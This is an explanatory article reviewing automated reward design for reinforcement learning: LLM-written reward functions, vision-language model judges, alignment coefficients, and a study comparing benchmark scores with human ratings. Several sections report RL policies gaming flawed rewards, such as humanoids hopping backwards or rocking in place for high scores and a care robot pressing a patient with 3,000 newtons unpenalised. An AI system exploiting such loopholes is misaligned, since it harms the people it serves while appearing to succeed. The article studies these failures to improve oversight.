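The human expert had more than 25 years of experience with the series and regularly ranked in the top 5% of players. The distances overstate how well the automated systems performed, because each figure comes from the best of ten runs. Still, a few rounds of search starting from one sentence produced three agents that finished higher on average than an agent with a carefully designed reward function.

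The person's comments made the clearest difference. If comments had no effect, a gap as wide as 10 against 3 would occur about 0.3% of the time. A gap of 10 against 8 would occur almost half the time by chance, so the counts are weak evidence of how much the wider search and the VLM judge added. These results bear on a question REvolve left open, whether people help a search more through their choices or their comments. In Gran Turismo, eight runs stayed within the limits with human comments and no selection, compared with only three with selection by a model and no human comments.

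The comparison isn't quite fair, however. The researchers instructed the model to summarise objectively, without calling any behaviour good or bad, whereas the person was free to criticise. The person was also one of the researchers, and a casual player might have given less useful advice.

### What the judge got from the video

To test the judge, Ma and colleagues took 100 pairs of policies from ten randomly chosen rounds. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 of the pairs from video, without seeing the model's answers. The researchers then measured how often different judges agreed:

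| Judges compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 78.5% |
| Model with people, using video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with people, using game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with people, using video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. Ma and colleagues treat the 78.5% agreement between people as an upper limit for the model, but a very good judge could exceed it. If every pair has a correct answer and people make independent mistakes, two people who are each right 88% of the time would agree on about 79% of pairs, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them 88% of the time. On the same assumptions, the model was right about 82% of the time with all its data and 67% with video alone.

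Video added less than three points of agreement to what the model could work out from the game's data, whereas people needed only the video. The model relied mostly on numbers from the simulator. That works in a video game, which records exactly where every car is, but a judge with only a camera beside a real road would have to rely on video, its weakest source. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may get much more from the same footage.

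### Sportsmanship on a stopwatch

The search used no hand-written fitness measure, but the final evaluation did. Studios normally ask expert judges whether a racing agent behaves well. Ma and colleagues wanted a systematic test, so they measured how long the car was in contact with other cars and how long it was off the track. They trained five GT Sophy agents and used the highest value any of them reached on each measure as the limit. An agent that exceeded the limits counted as finishing last.

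In the final races, the agent started at the back and drove four laps against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Its finishing place also came from these races, so the results table contains no human judgement of sportsmanship.

Contact time is a crude measure of conduct. It counts a car that gets hit from behind the same as the car that hit it, although GT Sophy's reward function is designed to distinguish them. A long, gentle brush counts for more than a short, violent crash, and a driver who forces others to brake without touching them adds no contact time. All five GT Sophy agents pass automatically because their own driving set the limits, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge favours GT Sophy.

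Ma and colleagues used no formula in two smaller tests. They wanted an agent that races in reverse in one, and an agent that drifts as much as possible in the other. Each test took only one run to produce an agent that people judged successful. Ma and colleagues can't say how close either agent came to the best possible driving, because they had no way to measure it.

### Checking a reward function before training

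The filter in step 2 was supposed to save training time by rejecting bad reward functions before any policy was trained under them. It uses the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced in 2025. The coefficient compares a judge's ranking of recorded behaviour with a reward function's ranking of the same behaviour.

A small driving example from that paper has four kinds of behaviour:

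| Behaviour | A person's ranking | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1st | 10 |
| Stays parked | 2nd | 0 |
| Arrives on 90% of trips, crashes on 10% | 3rd | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Always crashes | 4th | −50 |

The four behaviours form six pairs. The person and the reward function agree on five of them and disagree on whether staying parked is better than a 10% risk of crashing. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

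(5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

A coefficient of 1 means full agreement, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 is the average for random rewards. If the designer raises the crash penalty from 50 to 100, the risky driver averages −1, less than the parked car, and the coefficient rises to 1. A designer can find this fault with a calculator, whereas finding it by training a driver could take days.

Ties need a longer formula:

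coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of agreements and Q the number of disagreements. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y the number that only the person ties.

The filter needs enough comparisons to tell candidates apart. Suppose one reward function would agree with the judge on 70% of all possible comparisons and another on 80%. Their true coefficients are then 0.4 and 0.6. With ten independent comparisons, chance typically shifts each coefficient by 0.25 to 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 gap between them. With 100 comparisons, the typical shift is less than 0.1.

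When Ma and colleagues pooled the 400 comparisons from their ten runs, they found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict the judge's later preferences comfortably better than guessing. Each run collected only 40, and the last ten came too late to use, so the filter had no comparisons to use in the first round and only 30 in the fourth. Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results.

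Fewer recordings can be enough if they are well chosen. In the hungry–thirsty grid, coefficients from 12 varied rollouts closely matched those from 1,200. But 12 ranked rollouts provide 66 pairs, and the ranking had no errors because the researchers calculated it from the grid's fitness measure. The racing filter had to learn from an imperfect judge and only five policies per round.

### When people tune rewards with the coefficient

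The coefficient has been more useful to people than in the racing search. The 11 practitioners who chose between pairs of reward functions for the grid picked the better one 65% of the time unaided and 93% when they could see both coefficients. These figures don't include the work of ranking the rollouts, which somebody would have to do on a real task.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another group of 11 practitioners had to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They worked from 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, one of the researchers, acting as the expert, had marked the better landing. All the practitioners could see the total reward their current weights gave each video, and six also saw the coefficient, which was updated after every change.

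Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the group had the coefficient and 20% when it did not. The group with the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. Anyone could have counted the agreements from the totals, so the coefficient gave them no new information, but apparently few people do this well by hand. With five or six people per group, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

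Choosing weights was still slow with the coefficient. Participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program find the weights. The coefficient jumps whenever a pair switches from disagreement to agreement, which gives a learning algorithm no direction in which to adjust the weights. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces each jump with a smooth curve.

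Soft-TAC's loss for any pair can't exceed 2, whereas the usual loss for reward models keeps growing as the model scores the rejected clip further above the preferred one. Soft-TAC's loss flattens out as that gap widens, so badly misranked pairs have little effect on training. This helps when the judge made a mistake, but if the judge was right about something unusual, the model may not learn it.

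On Lunar Lander, weights learned from 148 comparisons by one person led to successful landings 70% of the time, about as often as the weights people had tuned with the coefficient. Weights learned with the usual loss led to success 50% of the time, but that difference could be due to chance. The task's standard reward function led to success 100% of the time. Muslimani and colleagues also used Soft-TAC in Gran Turismo to learn fast, aggressive and timid driving styles. The resulting agents drove differently, but the preferences came from lap times, collisions and similar measurements, so these experiments don't show whether Soft-TAC can learn a style that people recognise but can't measure.

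### Scoring each stage of a task from images

The racing judge could identify which car drove better, but a person had to explain what was wrong with the winner. *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Narin, 2024) had already added video to Eureka's feedback, but a hand-written fitness measure still selected each winner. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used a model both to select the winner and to explain what was wrong with it. The system, RDA, comes from Meta and uses GPT-5.

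RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks. For a humanoid that has to push a package to a target, it listed seven, including standing upright, walking behind the package, placing both hands on it and pushing it forward. GPT-5 then uses images from three rollouts of each policy to score every subtask 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial success or 1 for success, with an explanation. The policy's fitness is the average of these scores.

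One early humanoid leaned its upper body on the box instead of pushing with its hands. The judge gave it 0.5 for hand contact and explained why. RDA then rewrote that subtask to require both palms on the box, and changed the reward function so that moving the box forward earned little reward unless both hands were touching it. Early in one such search, the humanoid delivered the package every time but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction, which rose to 0.68 by the end. Eureka's humanoid, which kicked or threw the package, scored 0.28.

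| Tasks | Measure | Human-written reward | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Follows the instruction | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| | Benchmark success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Follows the instruction | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| | Benchmark success | 0.08 | slightly above RDA | 0.42 |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the images. On two of the tasks, adding visual analysis to a version of Eureka raised the instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82. Also adding the subtasks raised that score only to 0.84, but it increased the success rate from 0.83 to 1.0.

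GPT-4.1 rated videos from 1 to 5 on how well the behaviour followed the instruction. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one used in the search to reduce bias. But no person rated the videos, so errors common to both models could have gone unnoticed.

Averaging the marks also reintroduces the weights that a hand-written formula would need. Two of the seven subtasks for the package are about pushing it, so pushing counts twice as much as standing upright, although nobody chose that weighting. In one printed example, the humanoid stayed hunched over and never got the package close enough to the target, yet its marks average 0.64.

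The judge isn't independent of the reward function either. Its prompt includes the reward program, the value of each term during the rollout, and an instruction to support its marks with these values. For the leaning humanoid, it cited the low reward for hand contact as evidence of weak contact. That is sensible if the term works, but in REvolve's winning door program, the term for reaching the handle had the wrong sign. A judge that relied on such a value could mistake a fault in the reward for a fault in the behaviour, or the reverse.

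### A model that writes its own measure

LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe, needs no video. A person describes the robot and the goal in words, and a language model writes the fitness measure as a program:

1. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it.
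2. It turns the proposal into code that calculates a score from the recorded movements.
3. It writes a second piece of code that ranks the policies by that score.

LEARN-Opt repeats this three times, and the three resulting programs vote on the best policy in every round. The model writes the programs only once, so judging more policies takes almost no extra computation. People can also read the programs, unlike the reasoning inside a VLM judge.

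Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five robot tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. They then measured the results with ordinary hand-written formulas. LEARN-Opt never saw these, but Eureka used them as its fitness measures. All the scores below come from retraining on four new random seeds:

| Task | Original reward | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt given the hand-written measure, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
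|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ant" running, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid running, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 | 3.40 |

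LEARN-Opt's best run beat the original reward function on four of the five tasks, but its average run was worse on all five. Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running the system several times and keeping the best result. However, they used the hand-written formulas to identify the best of the ten runs, and someone without such a formula would need another way to choose. The three voting programs might be able to pick the best run, but the experiment doesn't show how well.

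The fourth column of scores shows how much performance was lost by using the model's own measures. When LEARN-Opt received the hand-written measure instead, its average ant sped up from 5.30 to 7.01 and its average quadcopter hovered much closer to the target. Results on the other tasks changed little, except for the pole, where they got worse. The right measure for these tasks fits on one line, which makes it easiest for a model to produce. Cardenoso and Caarls did not test anything like good driving, where it is unclear what the formula should be.

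### Where the fitness measure went

In the Gran Turismo system, the reward search found agents that raced fast and mostly cleanly, even though nobody wrote a formula for sportsmanship. The chicken-and-egg argument starts from the claim that somebody has to write a fitness measure before a reward search can begin, and this result refutes that claim if it is taken literally.

The weak version of the argument concerns the work of deciding what good behaviour is. Part of that work moved into the prompts. Somebody had to supply the rule in the racing prompts that a car is out of bounds when any of its four tyres leaves the racing area. RDA gives its reward writer the benchmark's own condition for success, such as a package being within 0.1 metres of the target. Writing down a rule like this is much easier than weighing it against speed, so moving the work into the prompts saves effort.

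Some racing policies overtake more and others touch fewer cars. GPT-4.1 made this trade-off when it chose between them, so no person decided how many places in a race are worth one collision. A designer who disagrees with a vision-language model's choices has to reword the prompt and see whether they improve, whereas a designer who disagrees with a formula can change the weight directly.

The designer needs human judgements to notice where the model disagrees with people. Ma and colleagues collected between 200 and 300 of them to check a judge that had made 400 comparisons in the main experiment. At that rate the model saves people very little work. It saves more if the same judge is then used in many more searches, and if the check still holds for the policies those searches produce. Better policies are likely to be harder to tell apart, so a judge that passed the check on half-trained racers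 would need to be checked again later.

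## The BIRD study of human ratings and benchmark scores

The results reported for Eureka, REvolve and RDA are hard to compare because each team tested its own system, with different tasks, language models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six reward searches run under the same conditions. Two of the researchers also watched and rated the resulting policies, so the benchmark scores can be checked against human judgement.

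### Six searches on 21 tasks

The BIRD comparison takes its tasks from four public collections of simulated robots:

| Collection | Tasks | What the robot does | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 | An arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects | Share of episodes that succeed |
| Gym MuJoCo | 5 | Simple bodies run, swim, balance or reach | Distance covered, time balanced or closeness to a target |
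| Assistax | 4 | An arm scratches, feeds or otherwise helps a person | Share of steps with the tool in place and suitable contact force |
| HumanoidBench | 2 | A humanoid walks or crawls | Average forward speed, with full marks at 1 metre per second |

The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions, eight in each of five rounds. Within a collection, every policy trained with the same algorithm for the same number of steps. All methods had the same budget except CARD, which writes one reward function per round and so trains about a tenth as many policies.

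Every task also comes with a ready-made reward function, the *reference reward*, which the researchers hid from the language model. Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R* used it to choose their winners, except on Meta-World, where they used the success rate. Of the six methods, only RDA chose its winners using a model's ratings of images.

REvolve did best overall and fell behind only on HumanoidBench, where RDA led. The other five methods were too close to rank reliably. But the reference reward or the success rate replaced REvolve's human evaluators, so this result supports its search method and doesn't test human scoring.

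The researchers also tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD. Only four clearly helped, and one of those was using task success as the fitness score. Splitting the population into two groups, a smaller version of REvolve's split into 13, made no clear difference, so it remains uncertain why REvolve's search works well.

### The same search with and without a formula

The cleanest test of a missing fitness measure comes from two searches that the researchers built themselves. They started from RDA, tried 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks, and stopped at one they called ERA-U. It adds five features to RDA. One gives the VLM judge numbers from the simulator as well as images. Another saves the policy at up to 20 points during training and keeps the version that earned the most reward, in case the policy gets worse later.

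ERA-S and ERA-U differ only in how they decide which reward function wins a round. ERA-U uses the judge's rating, while ERA-S uses the reference reward or, on Meta-World, the success rate. Both pass the judge's comments to the language model. Comparing them therefore separates the effect of the scores from the effect of the comments, which REvolve's experiments did not do, although here a model supplies both.

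The researchers ranked the methods by applying the Bradley–Terry model to benchmark scores instead of human votes. On each task, they compared every run of one method with every run of another, and the higher score won. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, but ERA-U's lead over REvolve is doubtful because the researchers also write that ERA-U outranks every formula-guided method except REvolve. Of the 20 tasks that separated the methods, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three.

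So performance dropped without the formula, but a good search without one still beat most searches that had one. The drop may be smaller than the ranking suggests, because ERA-S had an advantage on the ten Meta-World tasks, where it selected its reward functions by the same success rate later used to grade the results.

The benchmark did help the researchers develop ERA-U, however. No individual search had access to the benchmark score, but the researchers compared the 24 variations by their success rates on four tasks. The two ERA methods keep their places when the ranking leaves out those tasks, so ERA-U isn't merely tuned to them. But someone developing such a search for a task without a formula would not have had these success rates to guide them.

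### Two raters and 257 clips

A high place in this ranking means little if the benchmark scores are wrong, so two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 clips, each showing one rollout of a learned policy. The clips covered the 21 tasks plus one in which a robot washes a person in bed. The raters saw the task description but were not told which method had produced the policy.

Human raters scored each clip on up to two five-point scales. *Completion* was whether the robot had done the task, and *naturalness* was whether it had done it in the way the raters expected. They rated the Gym MuJoCo clips only for completion.

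The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the clips in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Collection | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
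| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.76) |

Over all the clips, the average rating and the average benchmark score are almost the same, but only because two opposite differences cancel out. The average rating is nearly twice the average benchmark score on Assistax and much lower than it on HumanoidBench.

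The intervals are wide because there are few clips and even fewer tasks. They still show that human ratings and benchmark scores agree better on Meta-World than on HumanoidBench, but they are too wide to show which of the two Assistax is closer to.

Both raters scored some of the same clips. Their rank correlation was 0.83 on completion, from only 24 clips, and 0.54 on naturalness, from only 17. Even on completion, they gave the same mark to just 42% of the clips. When one rater unknowingly saw a clip again, the mark stayed the same 84% of the time. The raters evidently ranked the clips similarly but used the scale differently, a problem that pairwise comparisons would have avoided.

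The raters' confidence in their naturalness ratings depended on the robot. On HumanoidBench, they marked all 73 naturalness ratings as high-confidence, and 70 of those were the lowest possible rating. They marked only 60% as high-confidence on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. People have a clearer idea of what walking looks like than of how a robot arm should open a drawer.

Both raters had worked on the study and knew the tasks well, so they don't represent the public or the patients an assistive robot would serve. This limitation matters less for the humanoids, whose faults were obvious, than for ratings of naturalness on the other tasks, where even these two colleagues often disagreed.

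### A high reward for hopping backwards

On HumanoidBench, the main fault was in the formulas. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, calculate the reward for each step of walking as a product:

reward = posture × effort × speed

The posture term is 1 if the head is at least 1.65 metres high and the torso is nearly vertical. The speed term is 1 at 1 metre per second or faster. The effort term is meant to discourage wasteful movement, but it only ranges from 0.8 to 1, so a humanoid that thrashes its arms as hard as it can loses at most a fifth of its reward. If it stays upright and moves fast enough, it still scores at least 800 points over 1,000 steps, above the benchmark's success threshold of 700.

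Many of the learned policies flailed. Nine of the 67 rated clips earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To show that the formulas were at fault, not just the learning algorithm, the BIRD researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards, the other rocks in place, and both earned at least 75% of the reference reward.

The walking formula has no term for the legs. Whether facing backwards lowers the reward depends on how the simulator measures speed, which Sferrazza and colleagues describe in two ways. According to their main text, the simulator measures speed along a fixed direction in the simulated world, so a robot could hop backwards along it without losing reward. Their appendix describes speed as relative to the robot's own body, which would give a backward hop little reward. The scripted policy's high reward suggests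 that the main text's description is correct.

Rocking can raise a robot's score under the crawling formula. Inside the tunnel, the formula gives up to 0.1 points for low effort, 0.25 for body height, 0.25 for orientation and 0.4 for speed. A robot that holds the right pose without moving forward can get 0.6 points per step. Rocking adds some speed reward on each forward swing, and the formula deducts nothing on the backward swing.

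For the main comparison of methods, the BIRD researchers instead scored the humanoids by average forward speed. Under that measure, a humanoid that rocks in place scores almost zero, but one that hops backwards could still get full marks. Each fix to the formula addresses one odd behaviour, which someone has to notice first.

The rank correlation of 0.26 doesn't describe this disagreement very well, because the raters gave most of these clips such low marks that there was little difference in rank to compare. The average scores, 0.33 from the formula and 0.10 from the raters, show the disagreement more clearly.

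Lee and colleagues had earlier reported that RDA's humanoids followed their instructions much better than Eureka's, but a model had scored them. The human raters in the BIRD study found that none of the methods, including RDA and ERA-U, was consistently successful and natural on HumanoidBench or Assistax. This shows that a search with a visual judge can still produce a humanoid that flails, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the HumanoidBench tasks were different.

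### A force that the camera did not show

When human ratings and benchmark scores disagreed on Assistax, the raters were often wrong. They gave the robot arm credit for reaching the patient and holding a plausible pose, but from the camera's distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient. Human judges had made the same mistake with the OpenAI robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

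Poor visibility may not explain the whole gap between the average human rating of 0.45 and the average benchmark score of 0.24. The benchmark measures the share of steps on which the tool is in place with suitable force. A robot that spends half the run reaching the arm and the other half scratching it perfectly would score 0.5, though a person could reasonably give it full marks.

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) set a target force of 3 newtons for scratching a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

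For comparison, Han, Park and colleagues pressed a probe against 29 parts of the body until volunteers could bear no more (*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, 2022). Their force sensor was rated to 500 newtons.

The reward for scratching includes the factor x × e^(−x), where x is the force divided by the 3-newton target:

| Force in newtons | Factor in the reward |
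|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.0005 |
| 3,000 | practically 0 |

Pressing with 3,000 newtons therefore earns the same reward as not touching the arm. The factor never becomes negative, so the robot loses only the scratching reward for that step. A run has 1,000 steps, so a single dangerous moment lowers the robot's total reward by about a thousandth of the possible maximum.

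Hinckeldey and colleagues also provide a separate reward for how the patient would like the task done. By default, it gives full credit for a force between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and has similar terms for speed and repeated touching. The scratching policy did poorly on this reward. One bad moment could hardly have lowered the score much, so the policy was probably unpleasant for much of the run.

The simulator may exaggerate the peak force because it builds the robot and the person from rigid, simple shapes, whereas real skin and muscle would soften a blow. Even so, nobody would have noticed the problem from the reference reward or the video, and a force reading would have shown it immediately.

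### Model judges and the best policies

Contact is also hard for models to detect. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 vision-language models could tell if robots had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, for which guessing gives 50%. The best model reached 77% across the data sources. On assembly tasks that depend on precise contact, no model exceeded 60%. Cropping the picture to the part that decided the outcome raised the best model's average by only 2.3 percentage points.

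The models in that test tended to rate unclear attempts as successes. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), some judges likewise reported contact in more than half of the cases where the gripper had touched nothing. But GPT-5 erred mostly in the other direction in a check on 100 real robot clips for *OSCAR* (2026). It accepted only about 10% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes.

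Special training can help a judge on a familiar robot. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge that reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by a robot model it had seen in training. On robots and laboratories it hadn't seen, it scored a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the model it was built from, which didn't have the extra training.

The BIRD researchers compared human ratings and those of their own judge, Claude Opus 5, with the benchmark scores of poor, middling and good policies. The human ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average at each level. The model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as people's were on poor policies and slightly closer on middling ones. On good policies, the model's average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42.

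A score near the top of the scale leaves little room for a judge to be too generous, so most of that error must come from marks that were too low. This wouldn't harm a search if the judge marked down all good policies equally, because their order would stay the same, but if it marked down some much more than others, the search could discard its best reward function. The averages don't show which of these happened.

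"Error" here means distance from the benchmark score, and the humanoids show that a judge may be right to disagree with that score. But this can't easily explain the doubling, because the human raters disagreed with the same benchmarks and their error stayed at about 0.23.

ERA-U's second place shows how much a search can achieve with such a judge. Most of the 40 policies in a search are far from perfect, so a big part of the work is rejecting the poor ones. The judge in ERA-U also had numbers from the simulator. As the policies improve, the judge must increasingly choose between good and very good ones, where it is least reliable. The researchers suspect that this could limit how much such a search can improve the policies.

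People also helped by checking the VLM judge's inputs. When the researchers inspected the clips, they found that some camera angles hid the outcome, and they rendered those clips again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. A better judge would not have solved either problem, because it would have received the same inputs.

### Better policies without a closer reward

The BIRD researchers used the *EPIC distance* to test whether repeated rounds of judging bring a search's reward functions closer to the reference reward. This measure leaves out differences between two reward functions that can't affect which policy is best, then measures how closely the remaining values rise and fall together. The distance is 0 if the two functions have the same best policies and about 0.7 if they are unrelated.

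The BIRD study measured how far reward functions were from the reference reward in Eureka, RDA, CARD and an automated version of the Gran Turismo search, using 14 tasks from Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo. On Meta-World, the distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions, so the language model's reward functions were already quite close to the reference reward at the start.

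Five rounds of revision didn't bring them closer. Across the 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On Gym MuJoCo, the distance rose for Eureka and RDA, stayed level for the Gran Turismo search, and fell only for CARD.

Smaller distances were not associated with better policies either. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on Gym MuJoCo. This is consistent with the reward design problem, where the only requirement is that the reward function trains a good policy.

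The researchers compared the reward functions on movements by policies that could already do the task. An early reward function may differ from a later one mainly in how it guides a policy that has just begun to learn, and this comparison would largely miss that difference.

### Dividing the work between people and formulas

The Meta-World results suggest that a formula is enough to score policies when success is a visible event, such as a drawer opening. The policies ranked in much the same order by success rate as by human ratings, so people need only check a sample. A model judge is a reasonable substitute if nobody has written the formula.

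For the humanoids, people should decide whether a movement counts as walking, and the simulator should measure its speed. Both are needed because people find it hard to judge the speed of an awkward gait, and hopping backwards counts under the formula. People could compare only the policies that reach the required speed. Early in a search, when no policy is fast enough, they would have to compare them all and judge which look promising, as ICPL's volunteer did with the jump.

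Safety limits need a different kind of formula from the ones in Assistax. Too high a peak force during a run should be enough to disqualify a policy, because an average over 1,000 steps hides a single dangerous moment. People could then compare videos of the remaining policies, with the force displayed on screen. The BIRD study similarly recommends giving model judges any measurement that the task depends on.

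In assistive care, some of what matters may be known only to the patient. Hinckeldey and colleagues give their simulated patients different preferred scratching forces, up to 5 newtons. A viewer can't see which force a patient would like, and a general formula can't supply it, but a real patient could say whether the scratching feels right. A safety limit would have to be in place first, so that no patient is exposed to a force of 3,000 newtons.

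Human checks are especially valuable for the highest-scoring policies, because if a formula has a loophole, a search tends to promote the policies that exploit it, as the nine humanoid clips suggest. Checking only the ratings that people feel unsure about would miss many errors. In the BIRD study, low-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark by 0.27 on average and medium-confidence ratings by 0.32, but these averages were too uncertain to show which group was further from the benchmark.

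This advice all comes from ratings of finished policies. None of the BIRD searches used human scores to select reward functions, so the study can't show whether human selection would have led the humanoids to walk normally. A direct test would run ERA-S a third way, with people choosing the winner of each comparison, and then have new raters judge the results. Choosing the winners would take only 35 comparisons per search.
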